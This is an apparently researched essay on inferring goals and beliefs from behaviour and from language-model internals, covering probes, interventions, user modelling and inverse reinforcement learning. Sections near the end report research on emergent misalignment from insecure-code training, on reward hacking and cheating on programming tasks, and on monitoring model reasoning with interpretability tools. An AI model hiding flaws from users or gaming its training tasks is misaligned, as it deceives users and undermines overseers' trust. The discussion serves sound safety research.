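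In the broadest comparison so far, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the behaviour of participants it had not seen better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. It also handled some changes to the tasks, such as a cover story with magic carpets instead of spaceships.

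Critics mostly dispute what this success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. It calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't. Both objections concern explanation rather than the accuracy of Centaur's predictions.

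Other criticism does concern prediction. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually recall about seven. A model of human behaviour ought to reproduce this limit even without training on that exact test.

It isn't clear that Centaur counts as goal-free. The transcripts usually tell participants what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible, so Centaur is given the goal much as the route models are given the destination. It may not always use this information. Liu and Ding (2025) found that Centaur often kept giving the original answers after they replaced the instructions with misleading ones. Llama could also have learned about goals from the enormous amount of human text it was trained on before Binz and colleagues fine-tuned it into Centaur.

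### Habit and the two-step task

Someone who has changed jobs may still drive towards the old office on Monday morning. The turns they took on past commutes explain this much better than their current goal does.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the two-step task to separate planning from this kind of repetition. A participant chooses between A and B. A leads to one pair of options, X, 70% of the time and to another pair, Y, 30% of the time, while B has the opposite odds. The participant then picks an option from the pair and may win money. Suppose someone chooses A, gets Y, the less likely pair, and wins. A planner would switch to B, because B leads to Y 70% of the time. Someone who repeats whatever came before a reward would choose A again.

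People did some of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so when that choice had been unlikely to lead to the pair they reached. The model that best fitted their choices combined a planner with a rule that repeats rewarded choices. This rule still depends on people wanting money, so it is only partly an example of behaviour without a goal.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, found that even this partial habit may be planning based on a mistaken idea of the task. When they explained the task in more detail, participants planned almost all the time. In their simulations, planners who misunderstood the task looked like a mixture of planning and habit under the usual analysis. In such cases, an observer would do better to model the person as still pursuing the goal, but with a false belief about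 the task.

Experiments with rats give clearer evidence that habits exist. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many hundreds of times may go on pressing it after the food has been paired with illness, even though they no longer want to eat it. Habit is therefore an exception to explanation by goals. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to produce a similar effect in people through longer training and failed in five experiments. A few hours in a laboratory may not be enough to create a habit in people, though years of driving to the same office could be.

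### When a goal variable helps

One might expect goals to help prediction most over long horizons, in changed environments and when data are scarce. The evidence is strongest for scarce data. It includes Peterson and colleagues' results and those of Bourgin and colleagues (2019). *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* trained a network first on choices simulated by a psychological model and then on a small number of real ones, and the network predicted people better than earlier methods did. Ziebart and colleagues' model, with 22 features, also predicted well from fewer than 2,000 trips, while Google needed millions of trips to learn a value for each road.

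The evidence for long horizons is limited. The 30-second tests included only one model without endpoints, and it was old. VISTA's own 30-second comparison included only models that predict goals. A useful next test would run AGMA or a similar model over 30 seconds or a minute, on walks long enough for people to reach a door or a bus stop.

Simple models have so far predicted better in changed environments, whether or not they contain goals. For TrajEvo, a language model repeatedly rewrote the constant velocity rule and kept the versions that worked best. On the familiar ETH and UCY recordings, the resulting rules had an average error of 0.35 m, compared with 0.20 m for the neural network MoFlow. On the campus recordings, which were new to both the rules and the networks, the rules had an error of 12.6 pixels, compared with 14.6 for the best network. The comparison included no model with an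 explicit goal. Route models transfer to new destinations because their designers give them the destination.

How much people's goals vary also seems to matter. Drivers on the same road are going to thousands of different places, so a model that ignores destinations loses a lot of information. In chess and most laboratory tasks, everyone has much the same goal, and the differences that help prediction are in skill, experience and beliefs. Pedestrians' goals vary, but over 4.8 seconds of walking, their current speed and direction already reflect most of what matters for prediction. Human text is more like driving, because writers want very different things and their purposes can shape many pages.

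Given enough data, flexible networks have matched goal-based models at predicting short-range walking, and they have often predicted behavior in laboratory tasks better than older theories. In chess, adding search still improved predictions over imitation alone, and nobody has run the comparison at scale for route choice. Matching a goal-based model's accuracy is no evidence that a network represents no goals, because the result about causal states applies to any optimal predictor, whatever variables its designers gave it. These comparisons measure how much it helps to build a goal into a model by hand. Finding out whether a network has learned to represent one requires examining its internal activity.

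## Do language models represent the people who wrote their training text?

Representations of authors are easiest to find in a network when the experimenter knows who wrote each text, as in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. Each author in it believes one set of propositions (A-type), another set (B-type) or both (O-type). A linear readout of the network's state identified an author's type with 98% accuracy, and starting the network from the average A-type state made it write mostly A-type text.

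The 98% is probably as high as it could be. Andreas measured it at the fifth token. Suppose that each token is one proposition, and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An O-type author then draws each proposition from either set with equal probability, so all five come from the same set with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$. An ideal reader gets the author wrong only in those cases. A third of the authors are O-type, so the ideal reader is right $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 97.9\%$ of the time.

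But under the same assumptions, anyone could match this accuracy by tallying the propositions, without a network. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the readout would therefore not be evidence of a learned model, because an equally simple function of the text gives the same answer. The intervention is better evidence, because only changing the network's state could show that the network uses what the text reveals about its author when it generates text.

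### Why probing and intervention are both needed

Researchers call such a readout a probe. It is a small classifier, often of the form $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of numbers that makes up the network's state at some point. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. An intervention changes the state, for instance to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction, such as the difference between the average states for two types of author, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

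A probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers can also intervene by pushing the network's internal state in a chosen direction. If the output changes, the direction affects it, but the network may not normally use that direction to keep track of the property being studied. A large enough push in almost any direction changes the output, so researchers compare the effect with that of random pushes of the same size.

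The two methods can also favour different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares them in three language models, and the best direction for reading a concept was not the best for changing behaviour in any of them. In Gemma, an open-weight Google model, the difference between the average states for truthful and untruthful text was nearly useless as a probe, scoring 0.596 where guessing scores 0.5. A researcher who relied on probes alone would have discarded this direction, even though pushing the state along it changed the model's answers.

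### Reviewers and chess players

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the best-known early example, a network with 4,096 units trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and could classify reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing this "sentiment neuron" at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas counts this as representing an intention to express a certain attitude to the product. But that attitude is easy to see in the text, since people who dislike a product usually use words like "broke" and "refund".

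Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. The records listed moves but not the players' ratings. A probe on the model's internal state could still tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with roughly two-thirds for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then shifted the model's internal state toward greater skill. The model won up to 2.6 times as many games against the chess program Stockfish, with the largest gain in games that began with random moves. A natural explanation is that random moves look like weak play, so the model continues as a weak player would until the intervention raises its estimate of the player's skill.

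This is good evidence that predicting text can lead a network to estimate something about the person who produced it. But skill resembles $\beta$, the number in inverse planning that sets how reliably an agent picks the best action, and is not itself a belief or a desire.

### What a model infers about its user

Much of the recent work concerns the person typing to a chatbot. In one of the most detailed experiments, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, 2026) had three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read a conversation and then answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, education, emotional state and whether the user meant harm. The models' answers served as labels, so the experiment measures what a model infers about its user, correctly or not.

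Holmov and colleagues then trained two linear maps. One compresses the model's state after the conversation into 128 numbers. The other transforms these numbers and adds the result to the state of a second copy of the model, which is given the question but not the conversation. Training adjusts the maps until the second copy answers as the first one did. The second copy can therefore get information about the user only through the 128 numbers.

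Researchers can edit these numbers, for example by moving them from the average for users the model classifies as male towards the average for users it classifies as female. In Llama-3.1-8B, these learned edits changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute. Edits of the same size changed 21% when computed from the model's full state and 13% when chosen at random. The learned edits also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Their advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where random edits changed 27% of the answers and learned edits changed about twice as many.

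The 78% is partly a result of training that aimed to control exactly these answers. The effects on other tasks are better evidence that the models use what they infer. Editing the inferred attributes of the user changed the protagonist of a story and a film recommendation, although Holmov and colleagues give only a few such examples. Editing the user's inferred intent also affected how often a model refused harmful requests, while editing the user's inferred gender had no more effect than a random edit.

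Many earlier studies gave models artificial cues, such as a sentence in which the user states their gender. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on cues like these were almost perfect on new examples with similar cues, with F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99, but scored only about 0.4 on what the models inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on other natural conversations. The first set of probes had apparently learned to recognise statements about the user, which helps little when a model has to infer the same thing from hints.

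The three models also represent users in partly compatible ways. After a single rotation to line up two models' 128 numbers, the second model's inference about a user changed to match the first's in 53–54% of the cases where they had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Different companies and institutes trained these models, so the similarity suggests that something in the data leads models to represent people this way. However, all three were also trained as chat assistants, and they may have learned some of this from that training rather than from ordinary text.

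Zhong and colleagues (2026), cited by Holmov and colleagues, found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely write that inference down. Reading a model's output is therefore not enough to find out what it has inferred about a writer.

### Could it be style or topic?

A probe for "university-educated" may only be detecting long words. To measure how much of a probe's success the text itself explains, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares its score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a simple classifier achieves from surface features, such as counts of short runs of letters or words. The ceiling is what someone could achieve from the full input, which Garg sets to 1 for most language-model probes because nobody knows the true value. The share of the available room that a probe recovers is then

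$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg applied this to a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, which used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's internal activity. The probes were 94–98% accurate. Predicting the same attributes from counts of words and letters was 92–98% accurate, and all of the probes fell within that method's margin of error. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes, so most of the information was in the wording itself. These scores therefore can't show whether the model represents its user.

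The same test can also favour the model. Earlier researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on two sets of sentences comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish words and their English translations. Surface features were no help, with an accuracy of 49%, because the wording was so different. The probes reached 97%, closing 94% of the gap between the surface features' accuracy and a perfect score. Researchers could test a probe for what writers want in the same way, by training it on one subject and testing it on another. For example, a probe trained to detect deceit in used-car adverts would have to detect it in cover letters.

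Separating a writer's desires from their style looks difficult at present. In all three of Holmov and colleagues' models, the user's intent, interaction style, trust in AI and tolerance of errors fell almost along one direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. Yet intent and style can differ, as when a fraudster writes politely but means harm. The overlap could partly reflect the data, since more than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, in which these attributes may often occur together. But it suggests that models of this size may represent something like "hostile text" where people would infer a purpose.

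Two other experiments that Andreas discusses have similar gaps. The evidence that models represent a writer's desires comes from a test made up of questions that people often answer wrongly online. A language model gave true answers 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% after a description of a careful Professor Smith who wanted to answer truthfully, and under 20% after examples of conspiracy theories. The model may have inferred what the answerer wanted or simply continued in the same register, and nobody examined its internals to find out which.

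The evidence for beliefs comes from stories and laboratory instructions. Using probes, researchers could read the state of objects from a model's internal activity with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. When they edited that activity to represent a full beaker as empty, the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out. Andreas describes this state as a belief that guides the next action. However, people who write laboratory instructions are usually right about whether the beaker is full, so the model could be representing the beaker rather than anyone's belief about it. To distinguish the two, researchers would need a case in which the writer is mistaken.

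Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, used mistakes of this kind in a behavioural test. Each of their 200 simulated scenes kept a sentence such as "Can you open the window?" the same but varied which characters knew that the handle was broken, which changes what the speaker means and what the listener should do. GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs, and Lombardi and Lenci suspect that earlier successes on similar tests came from shallow associations. The model was small even when they tested it in November 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Whether models track characters' beliefs is also partly a separate question from whether they represent writers. But keeping the words fixed while varying the reason for them is the right way to test whether a model represents the mind behind a text or only its style.

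### The same code for different reasons

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

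One explanation builds on Andreas's view of a language model as a mixture of possible authors. Training makes the example replies more probable. The model could raise their probability by learning that everyone writes insecure code, or by giving more weight to the kind of author who would hide a security hole from someone asking for help. The second change also affects its answers to questions about dinner parties and world politics.

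A second version of the training data supports this reading. The replies contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version gave almost no harmful answers. If the models had only learned a feature of the code, such as its style or topic, both versions should have had the same effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of programmers are malicious and hide a security hole in half of their programs, while other programmers leave one by accident in 1% of theirs. One insecure program multiplies the odds that its programmer is malicious by 50, which raises the probability from 1% to 34%. A second raises it to 96%. Now suppose that a teacher has asked for insecure programs, and that malicious and well-meaning programmers are equally likely to comply. The probability of malice then stays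 at 1%, however many insecure programs the programmer writes. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because one cause accounts for the evidence, so the evidence no longer supports the other.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on insecure code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features. Strengthening one feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced them. In the text on which GPT-4o was first trained, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely undid the effects of the earlier training.

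This study combines a readout with an intervention, and it links the change to something the model had learned from human text. It is less clear that the feature represents an author. A villain's quotation has a recognisable tone and genre as well as a source with bad intentions, so a feature for tone or genre would be active on the same passages.

Inoculation prompting generalises the example of the computer security class. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it before testing. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that this greatly reduced the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training, such as training on the insecure code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in models that learned to cheat on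 programming tasks. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated more than 99% of the time.

These results fit the idea that another reason for bad text weakens the inference to a bad author, but they don't require the model to represent an author. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction during training was to always speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. The instruction worked in the same way even though speaking Spanish is not a motive. Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This has the same structure as explaining away, but the context can explain any feature of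 the text.

The experiments are strong evidence against the view that models respond only to the wording of a reply, since the same code had different effects depending on why someone asked for it. They are weaker evidence that training changed a representation of someone's desires. A model could associate harmful code that nobody requested with other harmful text, and requested harmful code with ordinary teaching material, without representing what anyone wants. The breadth of the effect is some evidence against this explanation, because code with hidden security holes and malicious answers about world politics share few words, but a malicious person might write both.

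### Reading internal states in words

A probe can only detect what researchers have chosen to look for, and no list covers every motive a human writer might have. Newer tools produce open-ended descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another copy to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic, the AI company where they work, explains that nobody can check a description directly against what the state encodes, so they judge it by how accurately the second copy reconstructs the state. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions mentioned user traits implied by the context, such as gender or occupation.

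Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the training does not reward truth or readability for its own sake. A false detail could survive if it does not harm the reconstruction. For example, "the writer is a nurse" might help reconstruct a state that only encodes hospitals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

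Another tool reads out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary evidence that their improved version more reliably finds the unstated intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. An unstated goal that a model attributes to a writer would be a similar kind of result.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text matter more as models reason less in writing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but is finding it easier to translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models. The team does not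 yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence, so a description that attributes a motive to a writer is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

The student's email would make a good test. Researchers could give it twice to a model without chat training, once after messages about a fever and once after messages about a concert. If the model represents the student's motive, a probe trained on other excuses, such as broken laptops and late trains, should distinguish the two cases. Copying the relevant part of the model's state from one reading to the other should also change the reply the model writes for the student when the lecturer asks for a doctor's note.

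## Can beliefs, desires and irrationality be told apart?

Inverse planning infers goals and beliefs from behaviour, but a researcher must first specify how the planner works and what people might want. Otherwise, very different combinations of belief, desire and irrationality can produce the same behaviour. All three are therefore non-identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine them, unless the observer assumes something about at least one of them.

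### Rain and umbrellas

Alma thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and rates getting soaked as 10 units of discomfort. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance and rates getting soaked as 50 units. Both expect 5 units of discomfort from going out without an umbrella, so both take one whenever carrying it would cause less than 5. Someone who watches them leave the house can work out the product of probability and discomfort, but not either one separately.

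Bets don't always reveal a difference in beliefs, because what people will pay also depends on how much the winnings matter to them in each outcome. Suppose Alma thinks the chance of rain is 50% and Ben thinks it is 10%. If a pound is worth the same to them on wet and dry days, Alma will pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and Ben will pay only up to 10p. But if everything matters five times as much to Ben as to Alma on a wet day, and five-ninths as much on a dry day, Ben will also pay up to 50p, and will agree with Alma about every other bet on the weather.

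The same construction works in general. Let $P(s)$ be a person's probability for state $s$, and $u(s,x)$ the value to them of outcome $x$ in that state. For any other belief $Q$ that gives every possible state some probability, define

$$v(s,x) = \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(s,x), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_s Q(s)\,v(s,x_s) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(s,x_s).$$

Belief $Q$ with utility $v$ ranks every option exactly as $P$ with $u$ does. Ben's factors are $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and $0.5/0.9 = 5/9$.

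Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. Choices can show whether an account based on this assumption fits a person, but *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that other data are needed to show that the account is true. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) uses the example of a woman whose husband may or may not recover. If money were worth the same to her either way, her choices would imply that she believes one of the two outcomes has a probability of exactly 90%. But few people would expect money to be worth the same to her in both cases.

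*State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016) proves that a unique utility can be recovered from a new kind of hypothetical choice, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. Ben might be asked to choose between a 20% chance of a wet day without an umbrella and a 40% chance of a delayed train. The experiment fixes the probabilities, so the answer shows how much Ben minds the rain. But nobody can control the weather to offer Ben this choice for real, so an observer has to rely on what Ben says.

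The models of students and food trucks avoided this trade-off by assuming that a student likes Mexican food equally wherever the truck is parked. That assumption is reasonable for lunch, but it is less clear what to assume about the student who asked for two more days. A long, careful excuse could come from someone who expects the lecturer to refuse, or from someone who expects a yes but dreads a refusal.

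### Any desire fits any behaviour

Irrationality makes the problem much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ says how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and includes everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy the person actually follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, so more observation would add nothing.

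Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ when given $R$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so that $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. A commuter's driving to the station each morning is therefore compatible with wanting to be at the station or anywhere else.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

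- **An indifferent planner with no reward.** The planner $p_\pi$ always returns $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere. The commuter wants nothing and drives to the station anyway.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for doing what was done.** The planner $p_g$ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for all others. The commuter is perfectly rational and wants each turn of the steering wheel for its own sake.
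- **The double negation of the greedy pair.** For any planner, define $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p_g)(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. The commuter hates every turn and reliably does what they hate most.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the commuter. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever an assistant does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward compatible with the commuter's behavior.

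### Why simplicity does not settle it

Description length gave a reason to prefer goals to tables of turns, so it might also be expected to rule out strange goals. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any compatible pair yields $\pi$ in one short step, by running the planner on the reward. The indifferent pair can in turn be built from $\pi$ with a few more symbols. So for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

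$$K(\pi) \leq K(p,R) + c_1 \quad \text{and} \quad K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(\pi) + c_2,$$

which together give $K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$. The indifferent pair is within a few bits of the shortest pair there is, and the same argument covers the other two.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is much longer than the degenerate pairs. Unlike them, it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, in one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, and even within one person from day to day.

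These points show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour. The shortest program for a commuter's policy may well consist of a map, a route finder and a destination, as in the commuter town. The indifferent planner would then contain all three and be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. So the conjecture could be false, and a simplicity prior could slightly favour the reasonable pair.

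The reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ is a problem even then, because it is compatible whenever $(p, R)$ is and needs only two extra minus signs. Under a prior that halves with each bit, even a small difference matters, but which pair needs the minus signs depends on the language. Engineers often write programs that minimise a loss, and these are no longer than programs that maximise a reward. One such program fits both a person who wants the loss to be low and a person who wants it to be high but always makes it as low as possible. Since the program is the same for both, simplicity can't be used to tell which description is right.

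Counting computing time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the planner's length favours the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's length favours the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally long excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest can still meet this requirement.

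### More environments help with a different ambiguity

Rewards are ambiguous even to an observer who knows exactly how someone plans. Suppose a commuter turns left at home, reaches a square and drives on to the station. One reward function gives 10 points for arriving. Another gives 4 points for turning left at home, 6 for driving from the square to the station, 10 for arriving by any other road, and −4 for leaving the square in any other direction. Every route from home to the station earns 10 points under both, so the best routes are the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in general, when the environment and discount rate are known, behaviour identifies a reward only up to adjustments of this kind, each defined by assigning a number to every situation.

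A change in the environment can reveal which of two desires explains a person's behaviour. If a new one-way system brings drivers who turn left back home, a commuter who only wants to reach the station will stop turning left, while one who gets 4 points per left turn will circle the block for ever. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that combining several environments reduces this ambiguity.

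It does not help identify the planner, because $\pi$ already specifies what the commuter does in every situation, including under the one-way system, and the degenerate pairs match all of that behavior.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot show what people want or how well they reason, so an observer also needs normative assumptions about one or the other. They compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

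The usual normative assumption is the noisily rational planner, which takes better actions more often. It always gives an answer, even when it is wrong about the person. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly what a noisily rational agent would do for some reward. One such reward is the logarithm of the action's probability:

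$$R(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{R(s,a)} = \ln 1 = 0.$$

Every situation then has a future value of zero, and the planner chooses each action with its observed probability. If a graduate student misses 70% of deadlines, the rewards are $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$ for missing one and $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$ for meeting one, so the model represents the student as preferring to be late.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. None are if the model assumes perfect rationality. The noisily rational model still finds a reward with the right best actions, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. To get the person's whole ranking of policies right, it can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. Nearly every model loses these guarantees if it has the wrong discount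 rate or is wrong about what actions lead to. The guarantees concern exact agreement, so a small mistake might still do little damage. But the graduate student doesn't meet even the mildest condition, because the worse outcome happens more often.

Irrationality can also help an observer infer what someone wants, if the observer knows what form it takes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of what the rewards beyond it are worth, so their behavior reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward that is. The paper also found that assuming the wrong bias can lead to large errors about what people want.

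Recent research has not removed the need for such assumptions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) still assumes that players are approximately optimal, and aims to recover a reward that preserves how they respond to each other rather than the exact reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. They find that both fields assume people maximise expected reward and struggle with identification.

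### Learning the planner from data

If no one knows how people plan, a system could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents in small mazes where the true rewards were known. The 12 types of agent included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. They modeled the planner with a neural network and assumed that each agent plans the same way in similar mazes.

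That assumption is not enough, because an agent that always minimises $-R$ also plans in the same way everywhere. The researchers therefore also assumed either that they knew the rewards in some of the mazes or that the agent was close to rational. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the agent.

They judged an inferred reward by having a perfect planner maximize it and measuring how much true reward the planner earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed. The table shows the results for a fully rational agent.

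| Method | True reward earned (% of maximum) | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 87.3 | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner where rewards are known | 86.9 | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rationality | 88.5 | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6 | 72.4% |
| Assume perfect rationality, with an exact planner in place of the network | 98.1 | 25.7% |

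The method that best predicted the agent's moves was almost useless for finding out what the agent wanted, while the method that found the best reward was the worst at prediction. Some prediction errors matter little because several moves are often equally good. The 2.6% figure also calls for caution because the paper reports exactly the same number for every type of agent. But a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn, also from scratch, did no better, averaging −3.9%.

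Across all 12 types, learning the planner earned 89.5% of the maximum reward when some rewards were known and 86.4% when it started near rationality, compared with 79.7% for assuming noisy rationality and 67.0% for assuming perfect rationality. The exact planner did very well with a rational agent but earned only 8.7% with a noisy one. These results come from toy mazes and a 2019 network that handled planning poorly. Better networks would narrow the gap to the exact planner, but they would not remove the need for the extra assumption.

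One could also assume that all people share a planner and differ only in what they want. This excludes the indifferent planner in its plain form, since that planner would make everyone behave alike. It doesn't exclude the greedy planner, because everyone can share that planner while each person's reward encodes their whole policy. These rewards would be long if each were a separate table, but they can share the code for a map and a route finder. The assumption doesn't exclude the double negation either, and its two minus signs add to the description length only once for all of humanity.

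### Asking people what they want

Human text is full of statements about what people want, but making such a statement is itself an action, so it is part of the policy $\pi$. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that one of the simplest explanations of everything people do and write is that they are always rational and that their words are speech acts, chosen for their effect, like a dishonest politician's. Under that explanation, psychology papers about bias are just more behaviour to predict, and adding every other person's behaviour to the data doesn't change this. Similarly, the fact that someone said something doesn't establish that it is true.

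In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", are enough to give a system the concept of a preference. It can then use novels, encyclopedias and psychology papers as evidence about what people want. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong considers the anchoring bias, the pull of an irrelevant number on people's bids, to be formally very close to a taste. A system that learned from a few labels might classify the familiar cases correctly but misclassify all the others.

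In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A difference between the two may point to a bias, as when people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. This comparison would let an observer make fewer assumptions, though someone still has to decide that approval is a better guide than action.

Language models give some support to the optimistic scenario. To predict text in which people explain each other's behaviour, a model has to capture how people attribute behaviour to motives and mistakes. Several systems built on language models already match human judgements about goals in simple scenes. The text supplies many of the normative assumptions because its writers share them. Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence when the judges disagree with each other.

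### Looking inside the head

Two people with the same policy may have different algorithms in their brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which almost certainly wins, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose, judging by his manner. In this hand, the two desires are opposites. We could tell them apart if we knew her algorithm. If she wants money, it estimates her chances from the cards and stays in if they are good. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates them from his behaviour and stays in if they are bad.

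This works only if the observer knows which part of the algorithm represents the cards and which represents Bob. Armstrong's follow-up post, also called *Learning human preferences*, generalises the point. Someone with a complete wiring diagram of an agent still has to decide which component to label "beliefs" and which "preferences", and more than one labelling fits the diagram. If the labels carry no further meaning, the choice between them is arbitrary.

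The post also suggests constraints that would give the labels meaning. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new observations arrive, and a sudden change in preferences should tend to accompany a personal crisis. Andreas's test, that beliefs, unlike basic desires, depend on past observations, is a similar constraint. Each constraint rules out some labellings, but they all come from people's idea of what a preference is, not from the diagram.

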